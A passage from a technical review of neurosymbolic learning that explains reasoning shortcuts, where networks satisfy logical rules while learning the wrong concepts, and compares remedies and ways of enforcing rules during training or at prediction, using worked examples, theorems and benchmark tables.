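| Sum of three digits shown as photographs, all training data | Scallop | 91.7% | 90.6% |
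| Largest of 40 digits | Dolphin | 11.5% | 25.3% |
| Largest of 15 digits shown as photographs | Dolphin | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Handwritten formulas of seven symbols | Dolphin | 22.7% | 33.2% |
| Matching videos to descriptions, 500 training examples | Dolphin | 33.9% | 86.6% |

(In the tasks with photographs, each digit stands for a type of object, such as a car or a cat.)

The paper's largest gains, 48 points with Scallop and 53 with Dolphin, come from the video task, which the researchers ran only once. With 100 training examples, accuracy on the three-digit sums varied so much between runs that the 17-point gain is also uncertain. CLIPPER made little difference where the network already did well, and it lowered accuracy in several tests with photographs, although the researchers describe an improvement on every benchmark.

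On the three-digit sums, CLIPPER removed about a fifth of all combinations and kept the correct one for 89% to 96% of examples. For the remaining examples, it removed the correct combination, so the network trained only on wrong ones. CLIPPER increased computing time by at most 19% with Dolphin and 6% with Scallop.

CLIPPER helps a network find an interpretation that fits all the labels, but if several fit, it can't identify the right one. Suppose a network consistently misreads certain digits and still gets every sum right. It gives two images of the same digit the same wrong reading, so the misreading fits their similarity. CLIPPER can rule out such a misreading only if it wrongly treats images of different digits as similar.

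### A pedestrian mistaken for a red light

The standard example of a reasoning shortcut comes from a set of dashcam images called BDD-OIA. In a simplified version, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and can otherwise go. The training data record only the correct action. Suppose the network reports "red light" whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports "pedestrian":

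| What is in the scene | What the network reports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop |

Every action is correct, so this network has the same training loss as one that recognises both concepts. More images won't help, because the table already includes every possible scene.

The mistake matters once someone uses the concepts for another purpose. For example, an ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians. If the ambulance used this network, a pedestrian in the road would produce the outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the new rule would let the ambulance drive on. Explanations based on the network's outputs would also be false, because they would attribute a stop to a red light when there wasn't one. A proof that the car always stops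 for pedestrians would be about the network's "pedestrian" output, which doesn't detect them.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if people only need the original answers. A car that only has to choose between stopping and going under the original rule doesn't need to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. But neurosymbolic methods are meant to learn concepts that people can inspect and reuse, and shortcuts undermine that goal.

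*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of eight tasks that are prone to shortcuts. The tasks include sums of handwritten digits, patterns of coloured shapes, and real and simulated driving. The full driving tasks use about 20 concepts to determine four actions.

### Every reading that fits four sums

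One rsbench task, MNIST-Half, is small enough to solve by hand. The training data contain only the digits 0 to 4, in four kinds of pair:

- 0 and 0, labelled 0
- 0 and 1, labelled 1
- 2 and 3, labelled 5
- 2 and 4, labelled 6

Assume that the network reads each image separately and always reads images of the same digit in the same way. The first label means that it has to read 0 as 0, and the second then means that it has to read 1 as 1. Let t be its reading of 2. To get the other two sums right, it has to read 3 as 5 − t and 4 as 6 − t. All the readings have to be between 0 and 4, so t can only be 2, 3 or 4. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, list the three solutions:

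| Image | Intended reading | Shortcut with t = 3 | Shortcut with t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With either shortcut, the network gets every training sum right but misreads every 2, 3 and 4, which is half of the digits if the four kinds of pair are equally common. The errors appear when it adds a 3 and a 4, a pair that was not in the training data. The first shortcut gives 5 and the second gives 3.

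The sums in this example link the digits, so a network that starts by misreading one digit must also misread the digits added to it to keep its answers right. A shortcut can therefore make the network's digit readings less accurate than random guessing.

### Four causes

Marconato and colleagues express the number of shortcuts as a count. Let g be a combination of true concepts that occurs in the training data, α(g) the combination that the network reports for it, and β the answer that the rules give. Then

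number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g) − 1

Subtracting 1 at the end excludes the intended mapping from the count. The count covers only networks that give definite readings, and it depends on four things.

Whether correct answers require correct concepts depends partly on the knowledge that links them. Let A and B be two concepts that are each 0 or 1. If the answer is 2A + B, the four combinations give four different answers, so the network must get both concepts right to answer correctly. If the answer is "A or B", as in the driving example, three combinations give the same answer, and the network can confuse them.

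Adding a single pair to MNIST-Half, a 3 and a 4 labelled 7, removes both shortcuts, because neither gives the right sum for that pair. The training data in the driving example already include every combination, so there is no missing case to add.

A network that processes both digits together can interpret each pair independently of the others. If M pairs have the same sum, it can map each of them to any of the M, which gives Mᴹ possible mappings for that sum. Over all 100 pairs of digits, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings get every sum right. If one network processes the two images separately, only the intended mapping does. For example, two sevens must add up to 14, so the network has to map an image of a 7 to 7.

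If a network can get sums right without telling a 2 from a 4, training it only on sums gives it no incentive to distinguish them. An extra term in the loss can provide that incentive, for instance by requiring that a second network can redraw each image from the concepts. Both MNIST-Half shortcuts assign the same value to two different digits, which makes redrawing harder.

### What the theory guarantees

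Under some conditions, correct answers do guarantee correct concepts. According to a 2025 theorem that Marconato and colleagues review, any network that reaches the lowest possible loss has learned the intended concepts if two conditions hold. The count of shortcuts must be zero, and mixing concepts that give different answers must always lower the system's confidence. Semantic loss and DeepProbLog meet the second condition. For example, a network that splits its probability equally between "0 and 1" and "0 and 2" gives only 50% to each of the sums 1 and 2, so it can't fit either label perfectly. The theorem assumes unlimited data without errors, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the lowest loss.

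A 2024 result by Yang, Wei and colleagues is much more pessimistic. They measure how informative the labels are by counting the combinations of concepts that each label rules out, then averaging over the training data. In a version of the driving rule with three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), the car may go only if the light is green, with no red light and no pedestrian. A "go" label therefore rules out seven of the eight combinations, but a "stop" label rules out only one. If both labels are equally common, the average is four.

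The highest possible average is seven, which would mean that every label identifies a single combination. Yang, Wei and colleagues proved that whenever the average is lower, a network can give perfect answers and still have unlimited error on the concepts. This error is measured by cross-entropy, which grows without bound as a network becomes more certain of a wrong concept. The loss on the answers alone therefore gives no upper limit on the concept error.

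This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the theorem proves only that a bad network exists, not that training will find it. It also allows the network to be any function, including one that interprets every pair of images differently. It would be strange to expect labels to reach the maximum, since they would then contain as much information as labels for the concepts.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth had already shown in 2023 that a network can do much better under restrictions. They assume that the same network reads each part of the input separately, as in digit addition. The key condition is that when every part of the input shows the same concept, the answer is different for each concept. Addition meets this condition because two zeros make 0, two ones make 2, and so on. A label for whether two binary digits differ does not meet it, because two zeros and two ones both get the label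 "same". This is why 11 of van Krieken and colleagues' 20 networks could read zeros as ones and ones as zeros and still predict every label.

When the condition holds, reducing errors on the answers eventually reduces errors on the concepts. But if each input has k parts, the upper bound on the concept error shrinks only in proportion to the k-th root of the answer error. With two digits, cutting the answer error to a hundredth lowers the bound on the digit error only to a tenth, because a misread digit may cause a detectable error only when it appears twice. Guaranteeing half the digit error takes roughly four times as many examples for sums of two digits and sixteen times as many for sums of four.

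MNIST-Half also uses addition, but its training data contain no pairs of twos, threes or fours, the pairs that would rule out the wrong readings. Whether a network can obey the rule and still learn the wrong concepts therefore depends on both the form of the rule and which combinations occur in the data.

### Checking a task before training

Takemura and colleagues turn this into a search problem. A program receives the constraints and the intended mapping, then looks for another mapping that satisfies the constraints. If none exists, the task has no shortcuts. They prove that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. One alternative mapping proves that shortcuts exist, but proving that there are none may require ruling out an enormous number of mappings. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, like the counting problem behind semantic loss.

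A simpler test would be to swap two concepts and check whether the constraints still hold. If they do, the task has a shortcut, but a shortcut can exist even when every swap breaks a constraint. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rules are that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, with 2 followed by 0. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the outputs can also be 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, because rotating all the values together keeps both rules true.

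Takemura and colleagues ran their search on eight rsbench tasks. They also tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that keep all concepts distinct | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two binary digits differ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
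| Systems of equations | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| 3D objects | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Real driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Simulated driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The search took about half a second or less on every task, though it stopped after 10,000 mappings. The digit tasks need little extra information. In MNIST-Half, fixing the reading of 2 also determines the readings of 3 and 4. But for real driving and coloured shapes, the method had to fix every output, which takes as much information as specifying all the concepts. The two failures are puzzling, because fixing every output should leave a single mapping.

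The figures for shapes, objects and driving also don't describe the full datasets. Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight artificial examples for each of these tasks, and adding examples can only reduce the number of possible mappings. Bortolotti and colleagues' rsbench includes a different tool, countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts from the combinations in the data. It assumes that the network processes the concepts separately, because the calculation would otherwise be far too large.

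### More labels, more tasks and more rules

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. This can require many labels, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, and a sufficiently flexible network could learn the labelled combinations and still get the concepts wrong in the rest. A network that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about a digit or a pedestrian in one scene carries over to others.

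A pretrained model can now supply many of these labels. Marconato and colleagues warn that such models mislabel even basic concepts, and that these errors then enter the training data. But for everyday concepts like pedestrians and traffic lights, imperfect labels seem a better starting point than making a network infer the concepts only from whether a car stopped. Shortcuts are a more serious problem for concepts that pretrained models don't know, such as an unusual medical sign.

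Training on a second task that uses the same concepts can also help. Suppose the MNIST-Half data gave the product of each pair as well as the sum. The intended readings give products of 6 and 8 for the last two pairs. The shortcut with t = 3 gives 6 and 9, and the one with t = 4 gives 4 and 8, so each gets one product wrong.

The second task needs its own labels, however, and it has to rule out the unintended mappings. In a dataset with only two pairs, "4 and 5" and "3 and 2", combining sum and product doesn't do this, because swapping 4 with 5 changes neither. Marconato and colleagues describe this dataset and incorrectly claim that only the intended mapping remains. MNIST-Half avoids the problem because the digit 2 appears in two different pairs.

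Extra rules take less work to provide than labels if people already know them. In the driving example, one could add that a light can't be red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule when a pedestrian appears near a green light. The new rule would still allow the opposite error, reporting every red light as a pedestrian. Adding rules also wouldn't help with digit addition, where the rule is already complete.

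### What the cheaper remedies achieve

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, an rsbench task whose training pairs contain either two even digits or two odd digits. The task permits 35 shortcuts that get every training sum right. Without a remedy, DeepProbLog and semantic loss each classified only 8% of the digits correctly, and Logic Tensor Networks classified 13% correctly, when guessing would give about 10%.

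Reconstruction trains a second network to redraw the images. The entropy term, unlike the entropy regularisation that helped with unlabelled images, encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often across a batch. The table gives the F1 score for recognising digits, averaged over all ten:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
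| Reconstruction | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Entropy term | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Entropy term and labels | 96% | 31% | 98% |
| All three | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| Prototypes, with one labelled image per digit | 96% | 98% | 95% |

All three systems still merged digits with the reconstruction term, leaving 70% of the possible concepts unused. In theory, the term should have left only one shortcut, the one that keeps all ten digits distinct. The results with labels for 4 and 9 are an even stronger reason not to rely on the theory. If a network reads the digits separately, correct readings of one even and one odd digit determine the rest, yet DeepProbLog scored only 1% with these labels alone. It also needed the entropy term, which suggests that training got stuck before reaching the only solution that fits everything.

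Prototypes worked for all three systems. The network represents each image as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled images. The probability of a concept depends on how close the image is to that prototype:

probability of concept c ∝ exp(−(squared distance to the prototype of c))

If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. When training on a sum moves an unlabelled image, this formula links the move to labelled examples. The network can then switch to reading 2s as 4s, for example, only if it moves its images of 2s closer to the prototype of a 4. With an ordinary output layer, the correction for an unlabelled image depends only on the rule and the network's current predictions.

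Andolfi and Giunchiglia also checked how much of the gain came simply from having labels. They pretrained ordinary networks on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies, and then trained them on the answers:

| | No concept labels | Pretraining on labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, share read correctly | 8% | 64% | 97% |
| Coloured shapes, share of concepts correct | 39% | 92% | 94% |
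| Real driving, F1 for concepts | 8% | 5% | 16% |

(These are the results for DeepProbLog. Pretraining for the driving task used no altered copies.)

On digits, prototypes added a lot to what the labels alone achieved. On coloured shapes, almost any use of a few labels was enough. On the driving task, the result was poor even though the researchers labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts. The F1 score doubled to 16%, but it varied by about 15 points between runs, and a system with that score still doesn't recognise most of its concepts reliably. Prototypes did reduce the share of unused concepts from 82% to 35%.

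The method assumes that images of the same concept lie close together. That is plausible for a handwritten 3, but less so for "obstacle on the road", which could be a fallen branch or a parked van. The method also relies on having an example of nearly every concept. When the researchers left out the examples for two concepts in the shapes task, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 94% to 42%.

Renaming a network's concepts after training can fix concepts it has swapped, but can't separate concepts it has merged. If the network has swapped 0 and 1, someone can compare its outputs with a few labelled images and swap the names back. In the MNIST-Half shortcut with t = 3, however, the output "3" covers both twos and fours, so no new name will make it correct for both.

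### Using disagreement to find shortcuts

Sometimes the available labels and rules are consistent with more than one meaning of a concept. A network should then at least be uncertain about that concept, but networks trained in the usual way tend to be confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly.

A 2024 method called bears trains several networks with an added loss term that pushes them towards different solutions, then averages their predictions. Suppose three networks have each learned a different one of the three mappings that fit MNIST-Half. They label images of 0 and 1 the same way, but label an image of a 2 as 2, 3 and 4 respectively. The average gives each of these labels a probability of one third, which correctly indicates that the data don't determine what a 2 is.

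All three networks still get the sums right, and so does their average if it keeps each network's readings of a pair together. For a 2 and a 3, the networks read "2 and 3", "3 and 2" and "4 and 1", which all add up to 5. If the program instead averaged the predictions for each digit separately and treated the two digits as independent, it would give the correct sum a probability of only one third.

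This method doesn't remove any shortcuts, and it takes more computation because it requires training five to ten networks. But it needs no concept labels and can show which ones to collect. In the MNIST-Half example, a label for one uncertain digit would be enough, since correctly identifying a 2, a 3 or a 4 rules out both wrong mappings. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing labels this way worked better than the usual approach of requesting labels for concepts where a single network's predictions are uncertain.

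If the networks all get the answers right but disagree about a concept, at least one of them must have learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the intended concept or all made the same mistake.

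## Should rules be applied during training, at prediction, or both?

Reasoning shortcuts come from using a rule in training, because the network then learns whatever makes the rule give the right answer. A program that applies the rule only to a trained network's output can't cause them. But this approach leaves unlabelled data unused, and the program has to run on every prediction.

A third option is to run the same program during training too, so that the network learns from its repaired outputs.

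### Finding the best allowed answer

Constrained prediction usually means searching for the highest-scoring answer that the rules allow. Goldwasser, Srikumar and Roth (2012), in *Predicting Structures in NLP*, illustrate this with the sentence "Dole's wife, Elizabeth, is a native of N.C." Separate classifiers judge what each name refers to and how the names are related:

| | Highest score | Second-highest score |
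|---|---|---|
| Dole | person, 0.85 | place, 0.10 |
| Elizabeth | person, 0.60 | place, 0.30 |
| N.C. | person, 0.50 | place, 0.45 |
| Dole and Elizabeth | born in, 0.50 | married to, 0.45 |
| Elizabeth and N.C. | born in, 0.85 | unrelated, 0.10 |

The five top answers have a total score of 3.30, but they label N.C. as a person and Elizabeth as Dole's birthplace. Suppose the rules are that only people marry and that people are born in places. The highest-scoring combination that follows these rules labels N.C. as a place and Dole and Elizabeth as a married couple, with a total score of 3.20. This corrects both mistakes without retraining any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues report improvements of 2% to 5% on this kind of task.

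A program can't list every combination of answers for a long text. Roth and Yih (2005), in *Integer Linear Programming Inference for Conditional Random Fields*, write the rules as inequalities between variables that are either 0 or 1. If m is 1 when the program calls Dole and Elizabeth married, and p is 1 when it calls Dole a person, then "only people marry" requires m ≤ p. Any logical rule about the outputs can be written this way. Searching for the best combination that satisfies the inequalities can be very slow in the worst case, but Roth and Yih note that commercial solvers of the time could handle thousands of variables in a second if each rule involved only a few of them.

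Forcing a prediction to obey the rules can make it less accurate. Stoian and colleagues include a rule that a motorbike cannot be a bus in their list of driving rules. Suppose a network is shown a bus and assigns 0.7 to "motorbike" and 0.55 to "bus". Reporting both labels makes one mistake. Deleting the less probable label to satisfy the rule removes the correct one, which leaves two mistakes, a missing label and a false one. In *Inference with Classifiers*, Punyakanok (2005) proves that enforcing constraints can't increase the number of wrong labels under a certain condition, and finds that enforcement can help even when the condition doesn't fully hold.

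If a rule is true, repairing answers that break it can't lower the share of answers that are right in every part, because those answers already contained a mistake.

### Training with the rules on or off

In *Learning and Inference over Constrained Output* (2005), Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues compared two ways to train classifiers for a system that enforces rules at prediction. Separate training ignores the rules, while joint training applies them to each training output and then corrects only the errors that remain.

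Suppose five classifiers each answer yes or no, and the correct answers are no, yes, yes, no, no. The classifiers predict no, yes, yes, yes, yes, and enforcing the rules changes the fifth answer to no. Separate training corrects the fourth and fifth classifiers. Joint training corrects only the fourth, because the fifth answer is already correct after the rules are applied.

Joint training has the advantage of training the system as it will be used, but the learning problem is harder because the right correction for one classifier depends on what the others predict. Punyakanok and colleagues found that separate training did better when the individual problems were easy to learn, while joint training did better when they were hard, though sometimes only after many examples.

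Their theory gives an upper limit on the error of each method:

separate: error ≤ ε + √((d log m + log(1/δ)) / m)

joint: error ≤ √((cd log m + c²d + log(1/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of training examples, c is the number of outputs, d measures how flexible each classifier is, and δ is the chance that the limit fails to hold. The error of the best possible separate classifiers is ε. It is missing from the second formula because the theory assumes that joint training could in principle reach zero error. With c = 5, d = 10 and δ = 5%, the limits are:

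| Training examples | Separate, ε = 0 | Separate, ε = 10% | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 37% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 13% | 9% |

The real error may be far below these limits, so they don't predict where one method overtakes the other, but they suggest why joint training needs more data. Experiments on simulated data gave the same general pattern when the researchers varied ε and the number of examples.

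Roth and Yih tested the methods on a real task, finding out who did what to whom in a sentence. In "I left my pearls to my daughter-in-law in my will", the program has to identify the person leaving something, the thing left and the person receiving it. One rule is that no two phrases can have the same role for the same verb. They used simple classifiers that judged each phrase alone, and a conditional random field, a model that also takes neighbouring labels into account. Goldwasser and colleagues list the scores:

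| | No rules | Rules at prediction only | Rules in training and at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases judged alone | 58.15 | 74.49 | not tested |
| Conditional random field | 69.14 | 73.91 | 69.82 |

Adding the rules at prediction raised the simple classifiers' scores by 16 points, putting them slightly ahead of the more complex model, and they trained nearly 50 times faster than it did. Using the rules in training as well as at prediction lowered the conditional random field's score by four points compared with using them only at prediction, and training took almost four times as long.

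Those models used hand-designed features. The individual problems should be easier for a network pretrained on a large dataset, which by Punyakanok and colleagues' reasoning favours separate training even more. Neither experiment tested this.

### What a constraint loss costs

The 2005 comparison didn't include constraint losses. Wang and colleagues compare them theoretically with constrained prediction, for tasks where the network chooses one answer from a list. Let R be a model's expected error, the average of one minus the probability it gives to the correct answer, and let V be its violation rate, the average probability it gives to forbidden answers. Training with a constraint loss aims to minimize R + λV, where λ is the weight on violations.

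Call the most accurate available model f₀ and the model that this training selects f₁. Since f₁ has the lowest total,

R(f₁) + λV(f₁) ≤ R(f₀) + λV(f₀)

No available model has a violation rate below some minimum, V_min, so rearranging gives

R(f₁) ≤ R(f₀) + λ(V(f₀) − V_min)

The constraint loss can therefore increase the error by at most its weight times the difference between the most accurate model's violation rate and the minimum violation rate. If those rates are 3% and 1%, the error can rise by at most 2 percentage points with a weight of 1, or 20 with a weight of 10.

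Wang and colleagues prove that the error can reach this limit even when the rule is always true. If no available model is perfect, the most accurate one may sometimes break the rule, and training with the penalty can then select a model that breaks it less often but makes more mistakes overall. A large network that can fit both the labels and the rule should have little excess violation, and therefore little bias.

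In return, the constraint loss narrows the choice of models. The error R can't exceed 1, so the selected model's violation rate is at most V_min + 1/λ. With λ = 20, this rules out any model whose violation rate is more than 5 percentage points above the minimum. Measuring violations doesn't require labels, so a large unlabelled collection can be used to rule out most of these models. With fewer models left, one is less likely to fit the labelled examples by chance and then do badly on new ones.

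The size of this benefit depends on how many otherwise plausible models break the rule. Wang and colleagues work out one case, a linear classifier with c classes and a rule that forbids one of them for every input. Their upper limit on the model set's complexity, which measures its capacity to fit random labels, falls from √(c/m) to, at best,

½ × (√(c/m) + √((c − 1)/m))

With ten classes, the reduction is less than 3%. This example shows only that the effect exists, because a rule that excludes one answer in ten provides little information. A rule that allows only one route in a thousand should exclude far more models.

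### When repairing predictions helps

Wang and colleagues model constrained prediction with the same projection that Hu and colleagues used to correct training answers. This projection multiplies the probability of each forbidden answer by e^(−μ), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The strength μ ranges from zero (no enforcement) to infinity (strict enforcement).

Suppose the model gives forbidden answers a total probability of v. Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to 1 − v(1 − e^(−μ)). Dividing by this number lowers the cross-entropy by at least v(1 − e^(−μ)) when the correct answer is allowed. When the rule is wrong and the correct answer is forbidden, the cross-entropy also rises by μ. If N is the rule's error rate, the share of examples whose correct answer breaks it, then on average

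reduction in cross-entropy ≥ V(1 − e^(−μ)) − μN

Take a model with V = 0.10 and a rule with N = 0.02. The guaranteed reduction is largest at μ = ln(V/N), which is 1.61:

0.10 × (1 − 0.20) − 1.61 × 0.02 = 0.048

The guarantee is 0.035 at μ = 3 and disappears just below μ = 5. Strict enforcement assigns zero probability to the correct answer in 2% of cases, which makes the average cross-entropy infinite.

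Strict enforcement does less damage to accuracy if people only use the top answer. It gets every exception to the rule wrong, but a correct top answer stays on top whenever the rule allows it. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most N, which is 2 percentage points here. A rule with many exceptions can do much more damage, as Chen and colleagues found when they enforced overly strict rules about names.

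Wang and colleagues also prove that some amount of enforcement lowers the cross-entropy if and only if V is greater than N, meaning that the model breaks the rule more often than the true answers do. A rule with exceptions can still help a model that breaks it too often. But if the model has already learned how common the exceptions are, enforcing the rule makes its probabilities worse.

A practical test is therefore to compare how often the model's predictions and the labels break the rule on held-out examples. Labelling errors make this comparison less reliable, because an annotator's mistake looks the same as a genuine exception.

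### Why the two methods pull apart

If the rule is always true, enforcing it strictly reduces the cross-entropy by exactly the semantic loss. In the earlier traffic light example, the network gave "a traffic light that is not moving towards us" a probability of 0.32, and all the allowed worlds together a probability of 0.52. Removing the forbidden world raises 0.32 to 0.32 / 0.52, or about 0.62. If that answer is correct, the cross-entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.49, and the difference of 0.65 is the semantic loss.

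A network trained with strict enforcement therefore minimises

cross-entropy − semantic loss

whereas a network trained with a constraint loss minimises

cross-entropy + λ × semantic loss

The semantic loss has opposite signs in the two formulas. Two hypothetical networks show what difference this makes:

| | Correct answer | Other allowed answers | Forbidden answers | Correct answer after enforcement |
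|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Network B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

A constraint loss favours A, which has lower cross-entropy and a lower violation rate. But B is much better once a program removes the forbidden answers, because B mostly confuses the correct answer with answers the program can exclude, while A confuses it with answers the rule permits. The network that is best without enforcement is therefore not always the best one when the rule is enforced.

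Training with enforcement ignores large violations, which is a more exact description than Wang and colleagues' claim that it encourages them. The objective depends only on the correct answer's share of the probability given to allowed answers, so giving more probability to forbidden answers has no effect on it as long as that share stays the same. In the example with five outputs, joint training likewise left the fifth classifier unchanged.

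The difference matters if someone later removes the program or changes the rule. Network B would then give half its probability to answers that the old rule excluded. A network trained with a constraint loss can at least be used without the program.

### Using both

The two methods can still work together, but each can reduce the benefit of the other. If training already includes strict enforcement, every model assigns zero probability to forbidden answers, so the constraint loss is always zero and adding it has no effect.

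With weaker enforcement, a small constraint loss may still help. Suppose a model from ordinary training gives forbidden answers a probability of 0.1 on every input, and the rule is wrong for 2% of examples. Wang and colleagues' condition then implies that training with both enforcement at μ = 1.61 and a constraint loss would give a lower cross-entropy than ordinary training if the weight λ is below about 2.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a larger weight might also work.

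Another option is to train with a constraint loss and enforce the rule only afterwards, but if the loss has a large weight, enforcement may bring no further improvement. If the rule is wrong 2% of the time and some available model never breaks it, a weight of 50 or more reduces the network's violation rate to 2% or less. By the earlier test, further enforcement then can't lower the cross-entropy. This can't happen with a rule that is always true, because strictly enforcing it never increases the cross-entropy.

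If a rule is true, the theory supports enforcing it at prediction whenever the search is computationally feasible. The case for a constraint loss is strongest when there are few labels and many unlabelled examples, or when the network has to work without the program. This fits fairly well with Ahmed and colleagues' route-finding results, in which a layer that enforces the rule beat semantic loss on fully labelled data.

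### Built-in layers and the driving rules

The road videos in ROAD-R leave a lot of room for enforcement, since N is zero and ordinary models broke at least one of the 243 rules in more than 90% of their predictions. Each rule may still be broken only rarely, because a prediction counts towards that figure if it breaks even one. If each rule failed independently in 1% of predictions, 91% of predictions would break at least one.

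Giunchiglia and colleagues report that using the rules can make models more accurate and guarantee that they comply. Constraint losses alone left most violations in place, so the guarantee requires enforcing the rules on the output.

One way to do this is to add a correction layer to the network itself. CCN+, which Giunchiglia and other researchers developed later, adjusts the labels one at a time. Suppose a network gives "shark" 0.8, "fish" 0.3 and "trout" 0.6, and the rules are that every shark is a fish and no shark is a trout. If the layer keeps the value for "shark", it makes these changes:

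- "fish" becomes the larger of 0.3 and 0.8, which is 0.8
- "trout" becomes the smaller of 0.6 and 1 − 0.8, which is 0.2

With a cut-off of 0.5, the output is now "shark" and "fish". If the layer had instead kept "fish" and "trout" and adjusted "shark", it would have lowered "shark" to 0.3, and the output would have been only "trout". The order in which the layer handles the labels can therefore determine the output.

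A solver that processes all the labels together avoids this dependence on order, but it still needs a definition of the best repair. Suppose the network predicts "shark" and "trout" but not "fish". The repair with the fewest changes is to delete "shark", since keeping it requires both adding "fish" and deleting "trout". If the solver instead weights each change by the logarithm of the odds in favour of the network's prediction, deleting "shark" has a weight of 1.39 and the other two changes have a total weight of 1.25, so the solver keeps "shark".

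Because a correction layer is differentiable, it can be used during training, but training can then adjust the wrong score. Suppose a picture shows a trout, and the network gives "fish" 0.3 and "shark" 0.4. Since every shark is a fish, the layer raises "fish" to 0.4 by copying the "shark" score. With an ordinary loss, training on the correct label "fish" then raises the "shark" score, because the layer copied its value from there. The loss has to be designed to avoid this.

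### A test with artificial rules

Each real dataset has a fixed set of rules, which makes it hard to learn when enforcing rules helps. Buleshnyi and colleagues therefore created NeSySy, a program that generates both rules and data that obey them. A typical rule is a list of clauses such as "not A, or B, or C". Adding clauses leaves fewer allowed answers. To produce the data, NeSySy uses a neural network to map random inputs to outputs, then either discards outputs that break the rules or changes them to the nearest allowed answer.

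They compared a plain network, which predicts each output separately, with three alternatives. The first used a solver at prediction time to satisfy the rules by changing as few of the plain network's yes-or-no outputs as possible. The second used CCN+. The third was a sequential model, which was never given the rules but predicts the outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account.

The table shows how many percentage points each method gained over the plain network, with twice as many clauses as outputs. An answer counts as correct only if every output is right:

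| Training examples | Solver repair | CCN+ | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.29 | +0.82 | +8.36 |
| 400 | +6.14 | +0.02 | +9.40 |
| 4,000 | +2.91 | −0.59 | +6.14 |
| 8,000 | +2.40 | −0.89 | +4.82 |
| 16,000 | +1.70 | −1.31 | +3.91 |

The solver helped at every training set size, but it helped less once there were thousands of examples, presumably because a network with more data learns more of the rules from the labels and leaves fewer violations to repair.

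When the rules are true, solver repair can't lower this kind of accuracy, and it can raise it by at most the share of answers that break the rules. In another comparison with the same clause density, the plain network broke the rules in 10.5% of its answers, and solver repair raised accuracy by 3.9 points. Repair therefore made roughly 37% of the invalid answers completely right and left the rest valid but wrong.

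CCN+ had little or no benefit. Its drop at 16,000 examples is about twice the standard error, which is weak evidence that the layer does harm. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that the layer may have learned shortcuts, or that correcting outputs one at a time works badly with complicated rules. The second explanation fits their results, in which CCN+ gained 1.0 point with two clauses per output but lost 1.6 with four, although chance could explain both figures.

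A similar layer for numerical outputs did much worse. With two clauses per output, it raised the average error by 38% compared with the plain network, and with three or more clauses its preparation step ran out of time. Solver repair handled every case and reduced the error by 3% to 5%.

The sequential model's success is the result that most challenges the case for methods that use logic. In one comparison, it broke the rules in 1.1% of its answers, against 10.5% for the plain network, although it had learned the rules from the examples alone. The plain network's errors may therefore come partly from its inability to let one output depend on another, rather than from a lack of logic. With only 80 examples, the sequential model's lead over solver repair was within the margin of error, so the rules may matter most when data are very scarce.

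The sequential model still doesn't guarantee that its predictions satisfy the constraints, and a violation rate of 1.1% could be unacceptable in a safety system. Buleshnyi and colleagues propose combining the model with solver repair but haven't tested this. The combination would remove every violation but, by the earlier argument, could raise accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

These experiments used random rules that every label obeyed, which favours enforcement more than most real data would. When NeSySy creates labels by moving outputs to the nearest allowed answer, it uses the same operation as solver repair, which could give solver repair an advantage. More importantly, Buleshnyi and colleagues haven't yet tested constraint losses, and every training example was fully labelled. The results therefore don't show how well a constraint loss works when many examples are unlabelled, which is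 where it should help most.

### When only the answer has a label

NeSySy can also hide the individual outputs and label only whether they satisfy a formula. Buleshnyi and colleagues used this setup to compare DeepProbLog, which calculates the label's probability from the concepts its network predicts, with a plain network that predicts the label directly.

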